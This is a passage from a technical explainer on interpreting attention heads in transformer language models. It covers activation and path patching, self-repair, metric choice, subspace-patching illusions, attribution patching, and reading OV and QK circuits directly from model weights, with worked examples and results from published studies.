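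The scores are not shares of a total, since those in the second row add up to 1.33. A head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, so the effect of changing both generally doesn't equal the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Li and colleagues also warn against reading the split as a decomposition.

A large effect from patching the values doesn't mean that the head's OV circuit produced the difference. The matrix W_OV is the same in every run, so the vectors it multiplied must already have differed, either because the tokens were different or because earlier layers had written something different there. The result therefore also depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues changed many of the letters that the heads could attend to, so patching the values could have an effect that it could not have in the TransformerLens test of head 9.9.

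### Following a single path

An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component that reads from the head. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component.

Patching only the direct path from head A to the output can separate two explanations that look the same under ordinary patching. A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or cancels its effect. The patch changes the result only in the second case.

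Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda tried to rediscover the circuit by patching whole heads, every head they clearly detected belonged to the published circuit, but they missed many of its other heads. They concluded that finding the full circuit had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection. Path patching shows that a connection matters, but researchers still have to find out what information passes through it.

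### Self-repair

Removing a head often changes the output by less than the head's own contribution, because later components compensate for the loss. An early example of this effect, called self-repair, was the backup name mover heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. They first computed a head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token, not counting its effects through later components. They then replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and measured the change in the logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up for the remaining 0.3.

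Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of removing the head. Sometimes later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Part of the cause is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up what remains by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate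 that this mechanism makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough because the ratios are noisy.

Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally offset the head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron then subtracts 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Small groups of neurons do much of this offsetting, and copy-suppression heads such as 10.7 can have the same effect. Neither mechanism requires a backup that takes over the head's job, so the name "self-repair" can make the effect sound more purposeful than it is.

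Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect cannot show that a head is unimportant. Self-repair interferes less with finding the most important heads. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so ablating them still has a detectable effect even if later components compensate for much of the loss. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified, and on a narrow set of prompts the repair might be complete. Comparing a head's direct effect with its ablation effect would reveal many such cases, but it would not settle whether to call a head important if it contributes a lot and removing it changes nothing. Rushing and Nanda leave that question open.

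### Activations that no prompt would produce

An intervention can put a model into a state that no real text would cause. A large effect may then reflect a general breakdown rather than what the head normally does. Zeroing a head's output is especially risky because it can change the size of the residual stream considerably. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the logit of the correct token sometimes rose even though the head had been helping, an effect that only layer normalisation could have caused.

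A similar problem arises when researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words instead of replacing the words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on IOI, applying each to the second mention of the subject. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention with the other name, the name movers attended to the new indirect object, as they normally would. With noise, the name movers split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

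Zhang and Nanda then restored the value vectors of the S-inhibition heads. This brought back the whole clean result after the name swap (a recovery of 1.04), but only about half of it after the noise (0.49). Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps detect the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and do not dismiss every result obtained with noise, but they recommend swapping words wherever possible.

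Swapping words keeps both prompts natural, but the patched run may not be, because it combines one head's output from one prompt with everything else from another. Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the scale of layer normalisation fixed during an ablation and using path patching, so that the intervention disturbs less of the model.

### The choice of metric

Probability is an easy metric to understand, but it can miss effects. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second subject, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Patching in a head that works against this answer could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, and detection required a drop of about 0.027. The negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, so they didn't detect it. When they used the logit difference instead, they found both negative name movers.

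The size of a change in probability also depends on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is coarser still because it can change only when the top answer does, as with Xu's S-inhibition heads in OLMoE.

The logit difference avoids these problems and is unaffected by heads that raise both names equally. It is therefore suitable for studying how the model chooses between the names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next. It can also improve when an intervention merely damages the model, as the calculation of recovery showed. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most but recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work once the runs are complete. If the metrics give conflicting results, the individual logits usually help to explain why.

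### Patching a single direction

Researchers sometimes want to know which part of a component's activation carries a piece of information. Instead of replacing the whole activation, they replace only its value along one direction. If the direction is a vector v of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the projections of the activations from prompts A and B onto v, the patched activation is

act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

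*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching an activation along one direction can change the answer even if the model does not normally use that direction to carry the information. The patched direction combines two others. The activation's value along the first differs between the prompts, but no later component uses it. Its value along the second can change the answer but is the same on both prompts, so the paper calls that direction dormant.

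Suppose an activation has just these two coordinates, and is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Later layers ignore the first number, and a positive second number makes the model favour A's answer. Replacing B's whole activation with A's changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. Suppose we instead patch only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of A's and B's activations onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Their difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to B's activation, giving (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model favours A's answer through a pathway that was inactive on both prompts.

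Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search, a method for finding a direction whose patching has the desired effect on the output. In an MLP layer, they found a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names in IOI, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the published circuit. MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Patching directions in the residual stream is less risky. Using the same method there, they found a direction for the position of the names that also passed further tests of how the model uses it.

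Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attribute the observed cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. One possible defence of such a direction is that the component contains two signals that normally cancel, and the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because similar directions would then exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

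The algebra is undisputed, and it shows that changing the output by patching a direction does not establish what that direction normally does. Patching a whole head avoids this particular problem because the replacement is an activation the head actually produced. The problem arises when someone narrows a claim from a head to one direction in its output. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the whole head has almost none, the claim about the direction needs further evidence.

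### Variation between prompts

A patching score is computed from one pair of prompts, and researchers usually report the average over many pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this average as a statistical estimate that needs an error margin. They computed exact scores for every connection between components in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and found that the scores varied strongly from prompt to prompt. They also repeated the search for a circuit using each of 100 new samples drawn from their data. The circuits differed considerably between samples, and also when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or changed the search settings.

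With enough prompts, a head's average effect can be measured well even if the effect varies widely between prompts. If the effect has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.21 with 8 independent prompts, barely enough to distinguish the effect from zero, and 0.03 with 500. The variation may also be informative, because a head that does its job on only half the prompts will have a variable effect. More prompts do not help if the result depends on the type of corruption or the threshold for including a head, and Méloux and colleagues found that such choices also caused instability.

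Searches for sets of heads can magnify small differences, since a slight change in a head's score can move it across the threshold. Li and colleagues list the heads selected in three searches with randomly ordered letters. Five heads appear in all three lists, and another four appear in only one or two. One could reasonably call the five stable, but the evidence for the other four is weaker. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the results change.

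### A faster approximation

Patching every head at every position is expensive because each patch needs its own run. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens would require 120,000 runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients. The gradient measures how quickly the metric changes as an activation changes. The estimate for each head multiplies this gradient by the difference between the head's two outputs:

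estimated effect = (clean output − corrupted output) · gradient of the metric at the corrupted output

Nanda puts the saving for GPT-2 XL at a factor of about 30,000. The approximation assumes that the metric changes linearly between the two outputs. According to Nanda, it works reasonably well for the outputs of single heads, which are small compared with the residual stream, but badly for the residual stream as a whole.

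Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared the approximation with full patching on the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to continue abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. They took each head's average output on clean prompts, inserted it into prompts with scrambled patterns, and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer.

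The estimated and actual effects had a Pearson correlation of .983, but the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, was .60. The correlations can differ this much because a few heads with large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while the Spearman correlation gives equal weight to thousands of heads, most of which probably have effects close to zero. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

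When Pinier and colleagues zeroed the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, 2.4% of the total, accuracy fell from 71.5% to below the chance level of 25%. Attribution patching can therefore produce a good shortlist, at least for this model and task, but its ranking of the remaining heads is unreliable. Nanda recommends checking the shortlisted heads with full activation patching.

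## Reading what a head writes from its weights

Patching tests a head only on the prompts a researcher has chosen. The head's matrices are the same on every prompt, so a researcher can multiply them to calculate what the head would write for any token in the vocabulary. This calculation gives direct evidence for claims about mechanism, such as that the weights of head 9.9 copy whatever name it attends to.

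### The token-to-token matrix

In GPT-2 small, W_OV turns one vector of 768 numbers into another, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything to a reader. Elhage and colleagues make the matrix readable by combining it with the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U:

M = W_U W_OV W_E

W_E turns a token into a vector, W_OV turns that vector into what the head writes, and W_U turns the result into logits. M therefore has a column for every token the head might attend to and a row for every token the model might predict. Each column lists the logits the head adds if it puts all its attention on that column's token.

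Here is an invented example for a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Logit added to | Attending to "John" | Attending to "Mary" | Attending to "went" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| "Mary" | −1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| "went" | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

If the head puts 0.9 of its attention on "John" and 0.1 on "Mary", it adds 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 2.6 to the logit of "John" and 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5 to the logit of "Mary".

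With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has some 2.5 billion entries, so researchers look up particular columns or compute summaries.

A column is the same at every position in the text, which can explain some of a model's mistakes. Elhage and colleagues describe a head in a one-layer model that attends back to "keep" and helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The column for "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay", so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

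### Testing whether a head copies

A head that copies should raise the logit of the token it attends to, so the entries on M's diagonal should be large and positive. But a positive diagonal entry is weak evidence if other entries in its column are larger. A stricter test counts how often the diagonal entry is among the k largest in its column. Setting k above 1 allows for near-duplicates, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. In the table above, "John" and "Mary" pass with k = 1, and "went" fails.

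Wang and colleagues used a version of this test on their name movers. They took the residual stream at the position of a name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix, and applied the final layer normalisation. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the top five. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix. These heads then scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

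The vectors came from so early in the model that no later layer could have marked the name as the likely answer. The copy score is therefore good evidence against the idea that the name movers only relay an answer computed elsewhere. But it covers only names, so a head that copied every kind of token would score just as well.

Elhage and colleagues instead summarised M by its eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. Here v represents a weighted mixture of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this mixture raises its own logits. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong excess of positive ones suggests copying. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, which agreed with what Elhage and colleagues saw when they inspected the matrices.

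The eigenvalue summary can mislead, as a vocabulary of two tokens shows. If M has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1, but the second column is (3, 1), so attending to the second token adds 3 to the first token's logit and 1 to its own. If the rows are (4, 5) and (−1, −1), the eigenvalues are about 2.62 and 0.38, both positive, but attending to the second token lowers its own logit.

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so positive eigenvalues show that tokens promote themselves on average, though individual tokens may not. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying rather than proof. They also doubt that any single definition captures copying, because some heads in slightly larger models copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of the words themselves.

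### The effective embedding

M assumes that the head reads a token's raw embedding, but a head in layer 9 reads a stream that nine earlier layers have already changed. A common correction is to use the effective embedding, which is the output of the first MLP layer when its only input is the token's embedding. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, switch off the first attention layer to compute it, so that the result depends on nothing but the token. The matrix becomes

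M_eff = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

One reason for the correction is that GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. This makes W_U W_E symmetric, so without other layers the model would have to give "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". The first MLP can turn a token's embedding into something more useful for prediction.

McDougall and colleagues also tested whether the model still needs the raw embedding after the first MLP. They subtracted it from the residual stream there and measured the average prediction loss on 3,000 documents. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so later layers in this model don't need the raw embedding. The researchers then used the effective embedding to show from the weights that head 10.7 suppresses most of the tokens it attends to.

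The loss measurement does not show that a head in layer 9 reads only the effective embedding, since the layers in between also write to the residual stream. The correction also does not help in every model. Elhelo and Geva, whose method appears below, got better results with raw embeddings in Llama-3.1 70B. Heads in the first layer run before the first MLP, so the raw embedding is the right choice for them.

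### Successor heads

The copying tests use M's diagonal, but other entries can reveal other roles. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) used the effective matrix to look for heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They tested heads on numbers, number words, ordinals, letters, and the names and abbreviations of days and months. A head passes for "Monday" if the column for "Monday" gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. They call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

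"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" reports successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Its test is more lenient than the copy score, because when the input is "Monday", "Tuesday" has to beat only the other days, not the whole vocabulary.

If one matrix can increment both days and numbers, their representations probably have something in common. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a few recognisable directions, to the output of the first MLP. They found directions shared by tokens whose place in a sequence ends in the same digit, such as "2", "32" and "February". When they took the vector for "fifth", removed the direction for 5 and added the one for 7, the successor head's weights favoured "eighth". Counting only edits to a higher digit,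 this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Edits to a lower digit mostly failed because the head also favours larger numbers in general. The directions did not work for days or letters.

Gould and colleagues then checked what the same head does on 128 passages of ordinary text. They removed its direct effect on the output and looked at the predictions that became worse. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. Much of the rest came from completing acronyms, copying earlier words and predicting larger numbers, and 28.7% fitted none of these categories. The successor score had correctly indicated succession, but it could not have revealed the acronym completion because they had computed it only for tokens in sequences.

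### Scoring every head for twenty relations

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this kind of test into a general method called MAPS. They defined 20 relations as lists of token pairs. Some relations are simple operations on strings, such as copying a name or giving a word's first letter. Others involve knowledge (a country and its capital), grammar (an adjective and its comparative) or translation. For a relation R with a set of pairs D_R, a head's relation score is

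φ_R(M) = (number of pairs (s, t) in D_R where t is among the k highest entries in the column for s) / (number of pairs in D_R)

A head's score for capitals is 0.5 if it puts the correct capital among the top k tokens for half of the countries, such as "Paris" for "France". A second version of the score reverses the sign of M to find heads that suppress the related token. Elhelo and Geva set k to 1 for copying and 10 for other relations in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and two Pythia models. For two Llama-3.1 models they used 3 and 25, because the Llama vocabulary is more than twice as large and often has several tokens for the same word.

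The paper counts a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. To check this threshold, the researchers scored random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as the trained ones in each layer. In five of the models, no random matrix reached the threshold. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. Similar embeddings alone therefore cannot explain most of the results. But 15% is a low threshold, since a head in GPT-2 XL needs only 7 of 43 capitals in its top ten to reach it.

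Elhelo and Geva next compared these scores with what the heads wrote on real prompts, such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at the last word, multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the related token was in the top k. They did this once with the head's attention fixed on the last word and once with its attention unchanged. The table shows how well the two kinds of score correlated across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B.

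| Relation | Attention fixed on the word | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Word to compound | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Worker to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 |

With attention fixed, the result mainly tests how well the (effective) embedding approximates the vector that the head reads. A further drop under normal attention suggests that heads often attend elsewhere. Both problems are substantial for the last letter of a word. Context mattered more in some other models. In Pythia 12B, for example, the correlation for name copying fell from 0.86 to 0.57.

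A handful of high scores may account for much of the 0.95 correlation, since only three heads in Llama-3.1 8B passed the threshold for name copying.

Elhelo and Geva used ablation to test whether high-scoring heads matter for a task. They set the outputs of up to 150 heads in Pythia 12B to zero at the last position of the prompt, starting with those that had the highest relation scores. They compared the result with that of removing the same number of random heads, and also measured accuracy on tasks that use other relations.

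| Relation | Heads removed | Original accuracy | High-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Name copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| Year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
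| Adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Copying any word | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The result for capitals is very clear, because removing the selected heads destroyed the ability and left other tasks intact. For comparatives, much of the damage was more general. The experiment also tests the ranking of heads rather than the label "implements", because many removed heads had scores below 15%. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B passed the threshold for capitals, and 23 for name copying.

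Checking heads against a list of relations can find only the roles that someone thought to include. Elhelo and Geva therefore also looked for each head's strongest effects without choosing a relation in advance. They picked the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_OV lengthened most relative to their original length, listed the five highest entries in each token's column, and asked the language model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head in Pythia maps weeks to months, months to years and years to decades. In 80% of a sample, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In most of the remaining cases, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the judges could not see.

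### What a head can do and what it does

M describes what a head would write if it attended to a token. On a real prompt, and with the same simplifications as before, the head's contribution to the logit of token t is

Σ_k A(q, k) M(t, token at k)

If the attention weight A(q, k) is close to zero, even a large entry in M has almost no effect. A high copy score is therefore evidence that a head can copy names, but showing that it does copy them also requires evidence about where it attends.

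GPT-2 small has many heads with such unused or rarely used abilities. MAPS identified all three name movers and both negative name movers from the IOI circuit. Elhelo and Geva also report 25 heads with similar operations that earlier circuit work had not recognised. Their appendix gives a slightly different count of 21 additional name-copying heads, six of which Wang and colleagues had already identified as backups. That leaves 15 heads whose weights indicate name copying but which have no such role in the published circuit.

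The scores for these extra heads do not seem to be errors. When Elhelo and Geva forced these 15 heads to attend to a name, the scores from the weights and from the live outputs correlated at 0.94. Without this intervention, the heads copied names on some prompts and not on others. Head 8.11, for example, has a relation score of 0.88. Its score on live outputs was only 0.23 for prompts of the form "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 when the prompt gave two examples of a name being repeated and then a new name. Someone who read only the head's weights would have expected copying on both kinds of prompt, while testing only the first kind would have missed its ability to copy.

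A model may also be able to do a task without the heads whose weights seem suited to it. In Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva removed all 154 heads that scored above zero for turning nouns into pronouns, and accuracy stayed at 0.98. In the 8B model, accuracy at translating words into Spanish rose from 0.94 to 0.97 after they removed the 54 heads with a score for it. Other components may have compensated, or the heads may have acted at an earlier position, since the ablation covered only the last one.

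Later methods combine what a head writes with where it attends. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) multiplies the attention weight at each position by how much the vector from that position raises the answer's logit. If this increase were the same at every position, the score would rank heads the same way as attention alone.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) measures a head's use over a whole corpus. It averages how much attention the head pays from one type of token to another, along with the vectors the head moves. These averages describe the head's typical behaviour, and departures from them show what depends on the particular context. Heads already known to learn from examples in the prompt ranked near the top by this measure. Unlike M, both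 methods require running the model on text.

### What the matrix leaves out

M can represent only relations between single tokens. Elhelo and Geva had to discard pairs in which either word took up several tokens, which left too few English–French pairs to test any model except Llama. For 11 relations they also tried source words made of several tokens, and the correlations with live outputs mostly stayed about the same. The scores therefore generalise to longer words to some extent, but M has no column for an idiom or a position in the text. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that, besides heads that copy tokens, there are heads that copy a word's meaning in a form that does not depend on the language. These heads help with translation, and a test that looks for the same token in the output could easily miss them.

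Heads in early layers are harder to read this way because they often write information for later components instead of for the output. Multiplying by W_U assumes that a head's output is already in the form of a prediction, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies as the main limitation of such projections. An S-inhibition head affects the answer by changing where the name movers attend, and M has no entry for that effect. The GPT-4o descriptions fit this explanation, since GPT-4o found patterns in 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers and in 20% to 60% of those in the early and last layers.

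A newer readout called the Jacobian lens accounts for some of the later processing. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains, it estimates how a small change to the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, averaged over many prompts and positions. It then multiplies a vector by this average and unembeds the result. A researcher could apply the same step to a head's output, although the result would depend on the chosen prompts as well as the weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lens is still limited to single tokens and gives noisy results in early layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

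Other researchers use features instead of tokens, where a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for something recognisable. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) re-examines the IOI circuit this way and traces what previous-token head 4.11 writes and how induction head 5.5 reads it, a connection that a matrix of output tokens cannot show. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) applies weight analysis to the earliest stage of processing, where a model combines fragments of words.

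M also leaves out bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its results. Because attention weights sum to one, a head's value bias adds the same vector to its output wherever the head attends. Including it would shift every column of M by the same amounts. This would preserve the differences between columns but could change the ranking within a column, which most of the tests above depend on. The live outputs in Elhelo and Geva's comparison included this bias, so their high correlations suggest that leaving it out did little harm for those relations.

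Layer normalisation causes a different problem, because its rescaling depends on everything else in the stream. Researchers can fold the fixed parts of the operation into the neighbouring matrices, as McDougall and colleagues did. The remaining step divides by a positive number, which cannot change the order of the entries in a column. Statements about rank are therefore safer than statements about how many logits a head adds.

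Baroni, Schaeffer and Khara (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed LayerNorm from every GPT-2 model by fine-tuning, which raised the loss of GPT-2 XL by only about 0.03. In these models, a researcher can calculate the direct effect of a head's output on the logits exactly. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so an exact result for a head in the new model may not hold for the same head in the original.

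## Testing where a head looks by passing embeddings through its weights

Researchers can read W_QK much as they read W_OV. For example, if a head attends to earlier copies of the current word, its weights should give a high score when the same token is both query and key. This check needs only a few matrix multiplications, but Wang and colleagues did not have time to run it on the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit.

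### The embedding interaction test

Let E be a matrix with one row per token, where each row is a vector that stands for that token, such as its embedding or effective embedding. The matrix

S = E W_QK Eᵀ / √d

then has a row for every query token and a column for every key token. The entry S(s, t) is the score the head would give token t from the position of token s if nothing but the two tokens mattered. Elhage and colleagues studied token pairs in this way in models they had trained themselves.

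To test a claim, a researcher first lists the query-key pairs that should score highly if the claim is true. For a duplicate-token head, each token should score highly when paired with itself. For a head that joins fragments of words, "sap" should score highly as the key for "iens". The researcher then checks where each predicted key ranks among all the keys for its query.

Scores have to be ranked within one query, because softmax normalizes each query's scores separately. Here is an invented head with three possible keys.

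| Query | Scores for "red", "blue", "cat" | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| "red" | 2, 4, 0 | 0.12, 0.87, 0.02 |
| "Monday" | 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The score of 9 for "Monday" and "cat" is higher than the 4 for "red" and "blue", but it produces a much smaller attention weight. Adding 10 to all three scores for "red" would multiply each exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum. A term that depends only on the query therefore has no effect on the weights, but a term that depends only on the key does. If the head added 3 to the score for "cat" whatever the query, the weight on "cat" for the query "red" would rise from 0.02 to 0.24.

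GPT-2's bias terms include both kinds. With a bias b_Q on queries and b_K on keys, a query token with vector x and a key token with vector y have the dot product

(W_Q x + b_Q) · (W_K y + b_K)

Multiplying out the attention score (W_Q x + b_Q) · (W_K y + b_K) gives two terms that contain b_K. Neither involves the key-side vector y, so they add the same amount to every key's score, and the key bias never affects where a head attends. The term b_Q · W_K y does vary with the key, but E W_QK Eᵀ leaves it out, so a researcher has to add it back to get the head's actual ranking of the keys.

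A high score may also come from a key that the head favours for every query. Shuffling the predicted pairs can rule this out. For the pairs "red"–"blue" and "Monday"–"Friday", the comparison is

S(red, blue) + S(Monday, Friday) − S(red, Friday) − S(Monday, blue)

Each query and each key appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any term that depends on only the query or only the key cancels. The remainder measures how well the predicted tokens match each other.

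It also helps to compare the head with other heads. Related tokens already have similar embeddings, so many heads might give "red" and "blue" a high score without having any special role. Random weights show what the matrix would look like without training. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) uses a careful version of this baseline, which keeps a head's singular values (the strengths with which a matrix stretches different directions) and randomises the directions. Li built it to study the symmetry of W_QK, but it would suit the embedding test equally well.

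### A head that avoids its own token

Head 1.5 of GPT-2 small, often written L1H5, attends to tokens related to the current one but not to the current token itself. A 2025 forum post describes its behaviour with simple rules. The head attends from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and from "red" to "blue" and "green". It does not attend to "cat" when the query is "cat", even if the word occurs several times. If the text contains nothing from the same category, the head attends to the first token.

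The post's first experiment checked which inputs the head depends on. The prompts were shuffled lists of words from hand-picked categories, such as "blue sad cat purple", and the author marked in advance which positions each word should attend to. The head's score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the share of attention on the marked positions. It is 0 for a perfect match and 0.69 if half the attention goes elsewhere. Head 1.5 had by far the best score in the model. The author then replaced the output of each earlier component with its average. The match got worse when this was done to the token embeddings or the first MLP, but hardly changed when it was done to the position embeddings or the first attention layer.

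This result justified describing each token by its embedding plus the first MLP's output for that embedding. The effective embedding used for the OV circuit includes only the MLP's output. Many analyses of weights assume a suitable E, so checking the inputs first is a strength. But the check covers only lists of unconnected words, where the first attention layer contributes little. In ordinary text, that layer helps combine fragments into words, and head 1.5 may well depend on it there.

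After settling on E, the author computed scores for the whole vocabulary. The ten highest-scoring keys for "red" were all forms of other colour words, including "Green", "Blue", "Yellow" and "White". A clustering algorithm applied to the scores of 3,000 common English tokens found sensible groups. Scores were highest for pairs of tokens with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 and fell as the vectors became closer to identical.

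The map fits the rules about related and identical tokens, and it covers far more words than the prompts did. However, the clusters are weaker evidence because embeddings form sensible groups before any head processes them, and the post reports no map for other heads or shuffled pairs for comparison. Head 1.5's avoidance of the query token is more distinctive, though at least one other head does the same. Another forum post, a manual analysis of GPT-2 small's first layer, found that head 0.9 ranks the query token 49,125th out of 50,257 keys on average.

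### Splitting the matrix in two

The post then looks for the cause of this self-avoidance in W_QK. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part:

W_sym = (W_QK + W_QKᵀ) / 2, W_skew = (W_QK − W_QKᵀ) / 2

The symmetric part, W_sym, gives "red" looking at "blue" the same score as "blue" looking at "red". The skew part gives the two directions opposite scores, so it gives a token looking at itself a score of zero. A token's score for itself therefore comes entirely from W_sym.

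W_skew could still affect how much a token attends to itself, since that also depends on the scores of the other keys. The author tested this separately and found that W_sym alone reproduced the pattern, while W_skew added little. The largest singular values of the two parts, 1.86 and 1.35, are not very different, but W_skew produced much smaller scores when applied to real token vectors, which is better evidence.

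A large symmetric part is common. In a random W_QK, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts each account for about half of the matrix's squared size. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, found that in each of fourteen models, between 76% and 99% of the heads had a larger symmetric share than a random matrix would. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, found even more symmetry in models like BERT, which read text in both directions.

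The skew part can also matter a lot to particular heads. Li ran GPT-2 small with either the symmetric or the skew part removed from one head at a time. Removing the symmetric parts did 6.7 times as much total damage to general predictions as removing the skew parts, but removing the skew part of head 5.1 raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77. Head 1.5 does not seem to need W_skew, but that is not a good reason to ignore it in other heads.

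### Why counting negative eigenvalues proves nothing

A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ_i with perpendicular eigenvectors p_i, which can be given length 1. Leaving out the division by √d, the score of a token with vector x for itself is

xᵀ W_sym x = Σ_i λ_i (p_i · x)²

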